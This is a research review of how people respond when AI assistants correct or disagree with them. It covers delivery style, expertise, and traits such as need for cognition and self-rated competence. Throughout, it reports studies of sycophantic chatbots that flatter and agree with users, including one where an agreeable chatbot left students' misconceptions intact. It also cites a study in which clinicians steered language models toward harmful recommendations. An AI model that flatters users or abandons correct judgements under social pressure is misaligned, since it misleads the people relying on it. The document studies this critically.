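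In Cheng and colleagues' live study, intention to return differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations between approving and disapproving assistants. Both of Hruschka and Appel's chatbots disagreed with the user throughout, so delivery had a far larger effect in their study than approval had in Cheng's. However, the studies covered different topics, and their contrasts differed in strength. Hruschka and Appel told the blunt chatbot to avoid receptive phrases and use phrases that signal the opposite, which made it harsher than most assistants people meet.

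### Less to gain when the AI is already polite

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, selected replies to disputes from the same Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used, choosing only replies that found the poster in the wrong. Half were written by people and half by language models. A model then rewrote each reply to be softer and more receptive without changing the verdict, and 200 participants compared the originals and rewrites side by side.

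Softening the human comments raised their quality ratings by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.13 points for the models' answers. Participants also thought posters would be more likely to listen to the softened versions, and this preference was much stronger for the human comments.

The models' answers were considerably more receptive to begin with, and rewriting helped less the more receptive the original was. A developer therefore has a lot to gain from changing the tone of an assistant that sounds like a typical Reddit commenter, but much less if the assistant is already courteous.

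These participants were reading about a stranger's conduct, which might have made them unusually relaxed about criticism. Sympathy for the poster does not explain their preference for the softened human comments, because participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong preferred those comments by slightly more, 1.66 points.

Receptive language also scores as sycophantic on some tests. Isley and colleagues rewrote a larger set of human comments and preserved the verdict in 98 per cent of them, yet the rewrites scored higher on standard measures of social sycophancy, which count validation, indirectness and positivity. A developer who trained an assistant to score low on these measures might make it harsher without making it more independent. But softening can also change the substance of an answer. Asking two models to be more receptive was enough to move their verdicts towards the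 user, and training for warmth can lower accuracy.

### People separate agreement from flattery

When a warm assistant agrees with everything, observers can distinguish its warmth from its agreement. Rehani and colleagues developed their Social Sycophancy Scale with three samples totalling 877 people, who each read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else. In the second and third samples, some chatbots flattered and agreed with the user, while others challenged the user's view. Raters also scored how much they liked the chatbot, such as whether it could be a friend.

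The table gives results for those two samples in order. The last column shows standardised regression coefficients calculated from the published correlations. They estimate how each quality relates to liking when the other two are held constant.

| Perceived quality | Example statement | Correlation with liking | Coefficient with the other two held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.19, 0.12 |
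| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | −0.20, −0.27 | −0.43, −0.46 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.37, 0.41 |

Among chatbots that seemed equally obsequious and enthusiastic, raters slightly preferred the ones that agreed more. Without that adjustment, agreement seems unrelated to liking, mostly because chatbots that agreed also tended to seem obsequious, which raters disliked. Obsequiousness and enthusiasm, which mostly concern delivery, predicted liking at least twice as strongly as agreement did. The challenging chatbots seemed fairly enthusiastic, averaging about 3.6 out of 5 against about 4.0 for the flattering ones, so an assistant can disagree without seeming bored or cold.

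Someone who already likes a chatbot may rate it as more enthusiastic and excuse its flattery, so these figures don't show that enthusiasm makes people like it.

In an experiment reported in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted its stance to theirs or kept a balanced view, and that was either complimentary or neutral in tone. People felt less reactance towards the chatbot when it adapted its stance. Compliments made it feel more like a social presence, which increased trust.

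However, when a complimentary chatbot adapted its stance, people found it less authentic and trusted it less. Adapting had the opposite effect for a neutral chatbot. One explanation is that a change of stance looks like honest agreement on its own, but like an attempt to please when it follows compliments.

A sample of 224 can plausibly detect an interaction like this reversal. The finding suggests that keeping its own view is less risky for a friendly assistant than for a neutral one. It is only indirect evidence about correction, because the consistent chatbot gave both sides of the question and did not tell anyone they were wrong.

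### One correction written four ways

An assistant could correct the meal-box founder's two-year figure in any of these ways.

| Delivery | Wording | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "Your two-year figure is wrong. Half your trial customers left within three months." | She can hardly miss it, and she gets the reason. | She feels foolish and stops reading. |
| Indirect | "It might be worth exploring a somewhat shorter customer lifetime as well." | She keeps face and feels free to decide. | She takes it as an optional extra and keeps the two-year figure. |
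| Question | "How does two years fit with half your trial customers leaving within three months?" | She can find the mistake herself. | She explains the trial away, or feels that she is sitting an exam. |
| After an acknowledgement | "Running a trial was a good idea. It shows that two years is wrong, because half the customers left within three months." | She hears the verdict after something true and favourable. | She remembers the praise more than the problem, or finds it formulaic. |

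The indirect version is less harsh, but it omits both the evidence and the judgement that the figure is wrong. The question keeps the evidence, and without that evidence she could easily mistake doubt for curiosity. The acknowledgement has the best chance of keeping both her goodwill and the full judgement, if the praise is specific and deserved.

Missed corrections can also make people look more tolerant than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 founders receive the blunt version. All 100 notice the correction and rate the assistant 4.5 on average, and 40 fix their plan. Another 100 receive the indirect version, but only 50 notice the correction. Those 50 rate the assistant 4.9 on average, and 30 of them fix their plan. The other 50 think the assistant agreed with them and rate it 5.6 on average.

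The indirect version averages 5.25, an apparent gain of 0.75 points. If everyone had noticed the correction and rated it 4.9, the gain would have been only 0.4. The remaining 0.35 comes from people who did not realise the assistant had corrected them. Ten fewer founders fixed the error with the indirect version. An experimenter can identify who missed the correction by asking participants afterwards what the assistant thought of their plan.

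A polite correction need not be this vague. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the polite chatbot made people stop and think roughly as much as the direct one did. An assistant can also be direct and protect the user's freedom separately. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people made a direct request, then added that the other person was free to refuse. Such requests seemed less threatening than either direct or polite ones, and people complied with them more. The assistant could likewise tell the founder that the figure is wrong and that she can decide what to do about it. That would ease reactance but do little to protect her face.

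### How much of the dislike is about delivery

The model used earlier for traits can also separate dislike of disagreement from dislike of its delivery. In place of the trait it needs S, which is 0 for blunt delivery and 1 for soft delivery:

Y = b0 + b1·D + b4·S + b5·D·S

As before, D is 1 when the AI disagrees. Softer delivery raises the rating of an AI that agrees by b4, and of one that disagrees by b4 + b5. Disagreement changes the rating by b1 when the delivery is blunt and by b1 + b5 when it is soft. So b5 measures how much of the apparent intolerance of disagreement disappears with softer delivery.

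Cox and colleagues, Hruschka and Appel, and Isley and colleagues varied the delivery only of replies that disagreed, so their results can't separate a general preference for friendliness from an effect specific to disagreement. People like friendly chatbots even when there is nothing to disagree about. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people looked for an embassy on a map using directions from either a friendly or a curt chatbot. Both chatbots gave the same route, but users of the friendly one were more satisfied with the communication. Some of the benefit of a soft correction therefore probably comes from a general preference for friendliness rather than greater tolerance for disagreement.

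Cheng and colleagues' scenario experiment varied both the judgement a reply gave and how it was delivered. Disagreeing lowered the quality ratings of machine-like replies, and using a close friend's voice removed about 0.42 points of that drop, or roughly two thirds. The estimate is encouraging, but it comes from people imagining themselves in someone else's dispute, and a friend's voice is only one kind of soft delivery.

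Courtesy does not fully offset people's dislike of being corrected. In the same team's live study, people rated the disapproving assistant lower even though it was polite. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, most people chose the sycophantic AI even though all three AIs had the same instructions on tone. Softening the wording further may not help much, since it raised the scores of model answers by only 0.13 points in Isley and colleagues' experiment. Delivery probably explains much of the dislike of blunt corrections and a smaller part of the dislike of courteous ones.

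These estimates are averages, mostly from single sessions. None of the experiments gave the same person both agreement and disagreement, each in blunt and soft versions, so researchers cannot yet tell whether the people who resent a blunt tone are the same people who resent disagreement itself.

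## Experts and novices

Experts ask for criticism more readily than beginners, yet they are more likely to ignore advice that contradicts them. These findings are compatible because wanting criticism, acting on it and benefiting from it are separate things. Beginners probably have the most to gain from an assistant that corrects them, but they may not think to ask for correction or notice when it is missing.

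### Who asks for criticism

The main evidence on who wants criticism predates chatbots. *Tell Me What I Did Wrong* (Finkelstein and Fishbach, 2011) predicted that as people gained expertise, they would shift from seeking praise to seeking criticism, meaning constructive feedback on what they were doing wrong and how to improve.

They first asked 87 American students of French how much they would like an instructor who emphasised strengths and one who emphasised mistakes. On a seven-point scale, advanced students gave the critical instructor 5.45 and the encouraging one 4.25. Beginners gave them 4.92 and 4.96, so they had no real preference. The Learning Scientists' *Two Myths about Feedback (and Why the Myths are Wrong)* (2016) says beginners "overwhelmingly" preferred praise, but these ratings do not show that.

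In later studies, participants had to choose one kind of feedback. Among students describing their environmental habits, 92 per cent of regulars at campus environmental groups chose criticism, compared with 74 per cent of other students. In a study of people learning to type in German, 50 per cent chose criticism after the first trial and 82 per cent after the sixth.

A study of nail care suggests that feeling like an expert is enough to make people more likely to choose criticism. The researchers asked women how often they did things such as getting a manicure. The top answer on one version of the questionnaire was "more than once every 2 years", which made ordinary habits look frequent, while the other version went up to once a week. The two groups had similar actual experience, but all the women who had been made to feel experienced chose criticism, compared with 74 per cent of the others.

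Finkelstein and Fishbach argue that beginners and experts use feedback to answer different questions. Beginners want to know whether the goal is worth pursuing and whether they can reach it, so praise strengthens their commitment. Experts are already committed and want to know whether they are progressing fast enough. They take criticism as a sign to try harder and praise as a sign that they can relax.

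The researchers also assigned people to praise or criticism at random and measured what they did next.

| Outcome | Novices: praise | Novices: criticism | Experts: praise | Experts: criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised donation to Greenpeace from a possible $25 prize | $8.31 | $1.24 | $2.92 | $8.53 |
| Price they would pay for a manicure | $17.47 | $12.47 | $11.67 | $19.77 |
| Words typed correctly on the next German trial | 19.05 | 17.32 | 14.47 | 16.16 |
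| Rating of an article on city recycling (1–7) | 5.50 | 4.68 | 3.80 | 5.56 |

In the donation study, criticism lowered novices' donations by $7.07 and raised experts' by $5.61. In the model used earlier for traits, b1 is therefore −$7.07 and b3, the difference between the two effects, is $12.68. Three quarters of the novices had chosen criticism two weeks earlier, which shows that asking for criticism can be very different from responding well to it. Whether people received the kind of feedback they had requested made no detectable difference to the pattern.

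The typing study is the closest to using an AI, because the feedback came from a computer, but its "experts" had typed for only about seven minutes. They also typed fewer words than the novices. They knew they were about to finish, which might have changed how they responded to criticism even if they did not feel like experts.

Most of the samples were small, with about 13 people per group in the manicure experiment, so the true effects may well be smaller than reported. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research*, a page in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists 38 findings from the journal that published the work, but not this one. Of those 38, 24 failed to replicate, seven replicated and seven had mixed results. Researchers may choose to replicate findings they already doubt, and FORRT warns in *Has this study been replicated?* that the atlas is incomplete. The list is therefore a reason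 for caution about the journal's findings in general rather than evidence against this one.

There is firmer evidence that criticism can put people off learning. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people, in which failure feedback again led people to tune out and learn less. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) found that corrective feedback reduced the problem (*Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*). Telling learners only that they are wrong may therefore make them tune out, when an explanation would have helped them.

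### Who acts on it

Psychologists often measure how far people act on advice by asking for an estimate, giving them advice and then asking again:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the founder of the meal-box company estimates that customers stay for 24 months, and the assistant estimates 6. If she revises her estimate to 15, her weight on advice is (15 − 24) / (6 − 24) = 0.5. An industry veteran who moves only from 24 to 21 has a weight of about 0.17. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the assistant and 1 for someone who adopts its figure.

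In an experiment on forecasting events in 2016 and 2017, 70 US national security professionals put much less weight on advice than 301 members of the public did, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Participants answered questions such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017, and received identical advice labelled as coming either from people or from an algorithm. The public put more weight on the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted it under both labels.

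The professionals were less accurate because they ignored the advice. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, members of the public made better final forecasts than the professionals did. The groups differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men, but the result is still evidence that experts can discount advice more than they should.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice.

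The founder who praises the assistant's honesty but changes nothing could therefore easily be experienced. She wanted criticism, perhaps expecting a few small improvements, but did not accept that her central estimate was wrong.

Experts may also have less use for general warnings. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 people who used an AI to draw up shortlists, such as candidates to interview. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the options and, for some participants, attached a "provocation" to each criterion, a short critique of its risks, limitations or biases. The provocations could prompt critical thinking. The researchers identified the user's expertise as one of five factors that shaped how people experienced them, along with the task's urgency and importance, the user's responsibility for the result, and whether the user could act on the critique.

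An experienced recruiter may already know that ranking applicants by years of service penalises career changers, while a new one may learn something from being told. But Drosos and colleagues' provocations criticised the AI's suggestions, not the user's ideas, so they are only indirect evidence about tolerance for disagreement. Their study of 24 people is also too small to estimate how much expertise matters.

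### Who is right when they disagree

Whether someone should give way depends on how often they and the assistant are right. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p, the assistant does so with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the assistant is right is

(1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

An assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time will be right in 90 per cent of its disagreements with a beginner who is guessing, but in only 32 per cent of its disagreements with an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time. The beginner should therefore usually defer to the assistant when they disagree, while the expert usually should not. An expert who gives its advice little weight is making a mistake only if the advice deserved more.

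In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. Nearly half had at least ten years' experience after residency, and only three were still residents. The physicians answered alone, saw an answer with citations from an AI called CORA, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

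When the physician was wrong and CORA was right (171 cases), the physician switched to the right answer 110 times (64 per cent). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong (48 cases), the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65 per cent). Across these 219 cases, CORA was right in 78 per cent and the physicians ended up right in 64 per cent. If the physicians had accepted every answer from CORA, their overall accuracy would have been 87.5 per cent.

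This doesn't mean physicians should always defer, because they could not know beforehand how accurate CORA would be, and real cases do not come with four options and one correct answer. The physicians were also not always stubborn, since they gave up 17 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

Citations seem to have persuaded physicians both when CORA was right and when it was wrong. When physicians thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, they accepted 77 per cent of its valid corrections, compared with 34 per cent otherwise. But they resisted only 35 per cent of its mistaken corrections, compared with 92 per cent otherwise. The last two figures come from just 23 and 25 decisions. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have been more willing to say that the citations supported it.

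Other medical studies suggest that AI advice helps clinicians, though they do not always use it well. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved physicians' diagnoses whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. However, physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The paper also describes research by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

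### What beginners lose when an AI agrees

Beginners can do much worse with a chatbot that agrees with them than with one that corrects them. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, students repaired machine-learning programs with a correcting chatbot and an agreeable one. The researchers scored each program on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved. Students achieved an average of 49 per cent with the correcting chatbot and 5 per cent with the agreeable one. The 5 per cent figure was not significantly different from no improvement.

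The students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and followed both about equally often. But 47 per cent of interactions with the agreeable chatbot involved relying on unhelpful advice, compared with 3 per cent with the correcting one. One student asked a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm it, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The student later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

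Students also rated 12 statements about each program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The correcting chatbot made them less confident in their wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one had no detectable effect on that confidence. The harm seemed smaller among frequent chatbot users, but this interaction was estimated from 24 people and could easily be exaggerated.

In interviews, only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. Twelve said they had noticed no difference, and the other five noticed something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Some students blamed themselves for asking bad questions. Students with more knowledge of machine learning were no more likely to notice the sycophancy.

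Students liked the correcting chatbot no less, and they felt more engaged with it. It could correct mistakes in a friendly way, as in "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions", which may have helped.

One student did reject a valid correction. The student thought a model with only six features could not be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that do not apply elsewhere). The chatbot explained that it was, but the student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot low on reliability. This made sense from the student's point of view, because the chatbot kept repeating something the student believed was false.

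The study had no experts, so it cannot show that sycophancy harms beginners more than experts. Its correcting chatbot also had unusually good information, because another model with access to the solutions identified the student's misconceptions for it. An ordinary assistant would miss some errors and try to correct some true beliefs.

Beginners are vulnerable to those false corrections too. Experience with AI may offer some protection, though it is not the same as knowing the subject. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants saw written explanations for an AI's suggestions. Those without AI experience switched from a correct first choice to the AI's wrong suggestion 73 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for those with experience. But explanations in the form of bar charts misled the experienced group 59 per cent of the time.

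### Why beginners may not ask

A beginner often does not know which correction to ask for. An experienced founder might ask whether her retention estimate fits the trial data, while a first-time founder might ask only whether the plan looks good. A student in Bo and colleagues' study said of the agreeable chatbot, "I didn't ask for alternative ideas so it didn't give me any". The same student believed that a chatbot should correct users when they are wrong, so might have seen no need to ask.

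Beginners may also want reassurance that they should continue. If Finkelstein and Fishbach are right, a first-time founder could hear "your figure is wrong" as "you are not cut out for business", while an experienced founder could hear it as a problem to fix.

Still, between half and three quarters of the novices in Finkelstein and Fishbach's studies chose criticism when they could have only one kind of feedback. Novices and experts differed more in how they responded to criticism than in whether they chose it. An assistant that criticizes beginners' work only when asked will leave many of their errors unmentioned, but listing every fault may discourage them from fixing any.

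### Telling expertise from confidence

People who overrate their expertise may ask for criticism and then reject it. The nail-care study suggests that merely feeling experienced makes people more likely to seek criticism. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) summarises research showing that people are less likely to accept advice when they are confident in their first judgement. These findings come from different studies, so we don't know how often the same person does both.

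The earlier example of a user who cannot tell whether an unfamiliar assistant is good or useless also shows how overconfidence can keep people from correcting a mistake. Under the same assumptions about the assistant, if she is 95 per cent sure of her answer and it disagrees, she should still be 89 per cent sure. That is reasonable for a real expert. But if she is overconfident and is actually right only 60 per cent of the time on questions like this, 61 per cent of the answers she sticks to after the assistant disagrees will be wrong, even though her reasoning from her initial confidence is sound.

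A track record can separate the two. The Brier score, which Bo and colleagues used in their screening quiz, measures the squared distance between someone's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower scores are better. For a yes-or-no question, someone who is 90 per cent sure scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if right and 1.62 if wrong. A person who always claims 90 per cent certainty will average 0.18 if right 90 per cent of the time. If right only 60 per cent of the time, they will average 0.66, which is worse than the 0.5 they would get by always answering "50 per cent".

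An assistant rarely has enough answers from a user to calculate a reliable score, but it can ask the founder how sure she is of the two-year figure and what it is based on before giving its own view. If she says that the customers who left were all on a free trial, the assistant can check that against the appendix. If she says that she has been in catering for fifteen years, that may be true, but it is weak evidence of how long subscribers stay. Technical vocabulary doesn't reliably show expertise either, because people can learn the terms faster than the skill.

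Mistaking confidence for expertise can also make the assistant abandon a correct judgement. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether language models changed their diagnosis after a clinician argued for another one. Clinicians could steer the models toward both accurate recommendations and harmful ones. An assistant should therefore change its mind when an expert supplies new evidence, but not just because someone sounds like an expert.

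## Personality and thinking style

There is little evidence that people who enjoy hard thinking are more receptive to an AI that disagrees with them. Researchers have linked thinking styles to how people use AI and how well they judge its output, but these findings reveal little about how people react when an AI tells them they are wrong. How competent people think they are is more clearly linked to whether they act on an AI's objection.

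### What need for cognition measures

A short questionnaire can measure need for cognition. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used six statements, which people rate from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic of them) to 5 (extremely characteristic). One is "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Another is "Thinking is not my idea of fun", whose score researchers reverse before averaging.

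None of the six statements is about criticism or being wrong. The closest one is about activities that challenge a person's thinking abilities, which would include a hard crossword.

The heuristic-systematic model of persuasion, which *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI, gives a reason to expect a link between need for cognition and tolerance. In this model, people judge a message by simple cues, such as how fluent or expert it sounds, unless they have the motivation and ability to examine its content. Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, supplies the motivation. If an assistant tells the founder of a meal-box company that her retention figure is wrong, she is more likely to open the appendix and check if she enjoys that kind of work. She may then find that the correction has saved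 her business, which would give her a good reason to forgive the assistant for disagreeing.

### Interfaces that make people think first

The trait entered AI research through cognitive forcing, which means designing interfaces that make people stop and think before they can accept a system's advice. The idea came from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), it made people less likely to follow bad advice than explanations alone did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

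*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports that being forced to think improved accuracy more for people high in need for cognition. This does not show that they liked it, since people can benefit from something that annoys them.

In their 2024 experiments, Buçinca and colleagues tailored the type of AI assistance to the person. They first had 142 people choose exercise prescriptions with randomly varied kinds of assistance, and an algorithm learned which kind to offer in which situation. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, assistance chosen for accuracy improved decisions among both high and low scorers. Assistance chosen to teach people about the task taught them more than accuracy-oriented assistance did, but only among low scorers in the first of these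 two experiments.

The algorithm's choices also showed that low scorers seldom asked for help when it was available only on request. If the same is true of criticism, a button labelled "challenge my plan" would mostly attract people who like to think things through. This is a guess, because a recommendation about exercise is not an objection to something the user has said.

Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in a more current setting, where an AI writes a plan and then a draft based on it. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, three of which had an error planted in the AI's plan. Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, then rated them again and wrote feedback. Between the two ratings, some participants answered a question about the assumptions behind a step in the plan, some answered a question about what would happen if the most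 important step failed or changed, some answered both, and a control group answered neither.

Neither the assumptions question nor the what-if question significantly reduced overreliance compared with the control group. Need for cognition had only a marginal positive association with correctly judging whether the plan contained an error, and even the direction of that association is doubtful because the statistical model, which adjusts for traits, contradicts the simple averages. In the averages, people who answered only the assumptions question were the most accurate, followed by those who answered both questions, neither question, and only the what-if question. The model reverses this order. It also shows people doing better on tasks with planted errors, whereas the averages show them doing worse.

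Adjusting for traits can change results, but it would be odd for it to reverse all of these results, because the four groups had fairly similar traits. A simpler explanation is that the model predicted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. If so, people high in need for cognition were slightly less accurate.

The researchers compared how helpful people found the different questions, but did not examine whether people who enjoy thinking liked them more. In interviews with 12 other people, two did not want either question in the AI tools they use every day, because the questions interfered with their own way of checking and they already considered themselves critical of AI text. This is slight evidence that people who take pride in thinking for themselves may see a prompt to think as an interruption.

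### Enjoying thought and choosing AI

Yu and colleagues gave 498 US adults four short tasks, such as adding numbers or naming an Olympic medallist, and let them ask a chatbot for help. The researchers expected people with a higher need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking more, to ask less often, but found no significant association (β = −0.07, p = 0.50). The p-value implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.27 to 0.13. If the coefficient is in log-odds, as the size of the study's other coefficients suggests, that interval runs from 24 per cent lower odds of using AI to 14 per cent higher odds for each extra point on the need-for-cognition scale.

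General optimism about AI predicted its use but was almost unrelated to need for cognition, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.19 in four samples. In a separate sample of 600 people, those who scored lower on need for cognition expected help from an AI or another person to save them more time, with a difference of 5.4 seconds per task for each point on the scale.

This is a null result for behaviour, and it leaves open whether the trait affects how much people like an AI or how accurate they are when using one. It is also weak evidence about tolerance, because participants were deciding whether to use an assistant for trivial tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist, which rarely involve a belief people care about.

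### Does enjoying thinking mean wanting to be contradicted?

Enjoying thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, doesn't guarantee that a person wants to be contradicted. To welcome an objection, she has to read it closely, judge it on its merits, find it worth having, and value that more than she minds being wrong. Need for cognition plausibly helps with the first step and perhaps the second, but it does much less to ensure the last. A founder can love working out subscription revenue and hate hearing that she got it wrong, perhaps all the more if being clever is part of how she sees herself.

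Careful thought can also produce better excuses. A founder who enjoys thinking might notice that her trial ran over Christmas, that it was too cheap to attract serious customers, and that a competitor reports longer retention. Some of these points may be valid, but she could think of all of them without considering that she might be wrong.

The founder may also prefer seeing the evidence to being told the answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people high in need for cognition benefited more from AI explanations that came without a recommendation. Showing her the trial data next to her two-year assumption, without stating the conclusion, would leave her the interesting part of working it out.

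A better prediction is that need for cognition makes people more sensitive to whether the objection is any good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high scorer rates a disagreeing assistant 5.2 when its objection is sound and 3.4 when it is not, while a low scorer, who pays less attention to the argument, gives it 4.5 and 4.1. If s is the share of objections that are sound, their average ratings are

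high scorer: 3.4 + 1.8s

low scorer: 4.1 + 0.4s

The two scorers look equally tolerant when half of the assistant's objections are sound. The high scorer looks more tolerant than the other when 80 per cent are sound (4.84 against 4.42) and less tolerant when 20 per cent are (3.76 against 4.18), although her personality is the same in both cases.

Researchers who don't control for the quality of the AI's objections could find that need for cognition raises tolerance, lowers it or has no effect, depending on how good those objections are. To test the relationship properly, they would have to vary both whether the AI disagrees and whether it is right, and record participants' ratings as well as their decisions.

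### Being willing to change one's mind

Other questionnaires come closer to measuring tolerance because they cover beliefs instead of effort. Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise that view when the evidence is good. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be mistaken. Receptiveness to opposing views is a willingness to hear out people who disagree and judge their arguments fairly. A founder high in need for cognition but low in all three traits might put a lot of effort into defending her two-year figure.

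Ghosh and colleagues measured actively open-minded thinking with 13 items. Contrary to what one might expect, people with higher scores were less likely to revise their rating of the AI's work after answering a question about it (odds ratio 0.60, p < 0.001). For someone who would otherwise have a 30 per cent chance of revising, that ratio would mean a chance of about 20 per cent.

This doesn't necessarily mean that open-minded people are stubborn. The measure counted any change of rating, for better or worse, and people who had considered both sides carefully the first time would have had less to revise. The questions also gave them no new evidence.

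The accuracy results might help to decide between these explanations, but it is unclear whether the model behind them predicted accurate or inaccurate answers. As published, higher scores went with lower accuracy (an odds ratio of 0.72). If the model did predict inaccurate answers, the odds of a correct judgement were about 1.4 times as high for each additional unit on the scale. Open-minded people would then have revised less but judged the AI's work more accurately, as one would expect if they had been careful from the start.

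Hruschka and Appel's null result for intellectual humility concerns AI disagreement, but they measured persuasion, so humble people might still be less bothered when an AI disagrees with them.

Researchers have studied receptiveness mainly in the context of political conflict. *Why Won't You Listen to Me?* (Minson, Chen and Tinsley, 2020) introduced a scale that covers, among other things, whether opposing views make a person angry and whether the person looks down on those who hold them. More receptive people paid more attention to opposing arguments and judged them more fairly. Such people would probably react calmly to an AI that disagrees with them about a policy. But because the scale concerns disagreements about issues, it is less clear that they would react calmly to an AI that criticises their own business plan or their behaviour towards a friend.

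### Thinking critically about AI itself

People who question what an AI says may not welcome it questioning what they say. Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item scale of critical thinking in AI use through six studies with 1,341 people. It covers verification (checking an AI's claims and sources), motivation (wanting to learn how the models work and where they fail) and reflection (considering the wider consequences of relying on them).

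People who scored high on the scale said they checked AI output more often and in more ways. In a fact-checking task, they were also better at telling whether a chatbot's claims were true, so the scale measures more than how critical people believe they are.

Earlier research had consistently linked only one Big Five trait, openness, to critical thinking skills. The new scale, which measures how much people say they scrutinise AI, correlated with openness too, but also with extraversion, a generally positive mood and frequent use of AI. The researchers had expected a link with negative mood, which tends to make people more vigilant.

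People who score high on the scale should be good at accepting an AI's sound corrections and rejecting its mistaken ones. They might also be less easily pleased when an assistant agrees with them, since they would want to know whether it had any basis for agreeing. These predictions are reasonable, but the scale's validation covered how people check an AI's claims and did not include the AI challenging theirs.

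### Confidence in one's own competence

The clearest evidence about how people act on AI disagreement concerns their beliefs about their own ability. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 US adults made eight financial decisions, such as how to invest retirement savings. For each, they chose an option, saw a message from an AI and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

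In the last two decisions, the AI recommended a different option from the one the participant had chosen. When the AI had given advice on every decision, people who rated their own financial skill in roughly the top 30 per cent accepted 38 per cent of these recommendations, while everyone else accepted 73 per cent.

The study mainly tested abstention, in which an AI sometimes withholds advice. Half the participants had an AI that told them it would offer advice only when the advice would be highly valuable, then offered none on two of the earlier decisions. With this AI, self-rated experts accepted 53 per cent of the final recommendations, an increase of 15 points, while other participants accepted 68 per cent, a decrease of 5 points.

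The difference between those two effects was statistically significant, but only 115 people counted as self-rated experts. With a lower threshold for expertise, the difference was smaller and no longer significant. Participants' measured accuracy did not change the effect of abstention in the same way, which suggests that the effect depended on how competent people felt.

Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing patience with the AI. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 per cent during the study when the AI always gave advice, but did not fall when it sometimes withheld it. Self-rated experts also rated the mental effort of dealing with the selective AI at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the AI that always gave advice. The lower effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the rise in acceptance, so most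 of the rise has some other explanation.

The researchers found no sign that irritation at being contradicted was the explanation, although the AI that always gave advice disagreed with people about three times in the first six decisions and the selective one only about once. Among the 55 self-rated experts who always received advice, those the AI had contradicted more often were no less likely to accept its later recommendations.

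This result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to speak up, but a sample of 55 people is too small to be conclusive. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 41 per cent drop in the odds of later acceptance for each extra disagreement to a 65 per cent rise. People who made more mistakes also met more disagreement, which could hide an effect of irritation.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, using three of the same statements as Yu and colleagues, but published no result for it. Their data could show whether people who enjoy thinking are more willing to act on an AI's objection.

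### Self-esteem, narcissism and agreeableness

Self-esteem is a person's overall sense of their own worth, whereas feeling competent at finance is a belief about one skill. Narcissism is a grandiose self-image that depends on admiration, and it predicts trouble with criticism better than high self-esteem does. In *Threatened Egotism, Narcissism, Self-Esteem, and Direct and Displaced Aggression* (Bushman and Baumeister, 1998), people received a harsh evaluation of an essay they had written and could then blast loud noise at the person who had supposedly written the evaluation. The most narcissistic people retaliated most, while self-esteem made no such difference.

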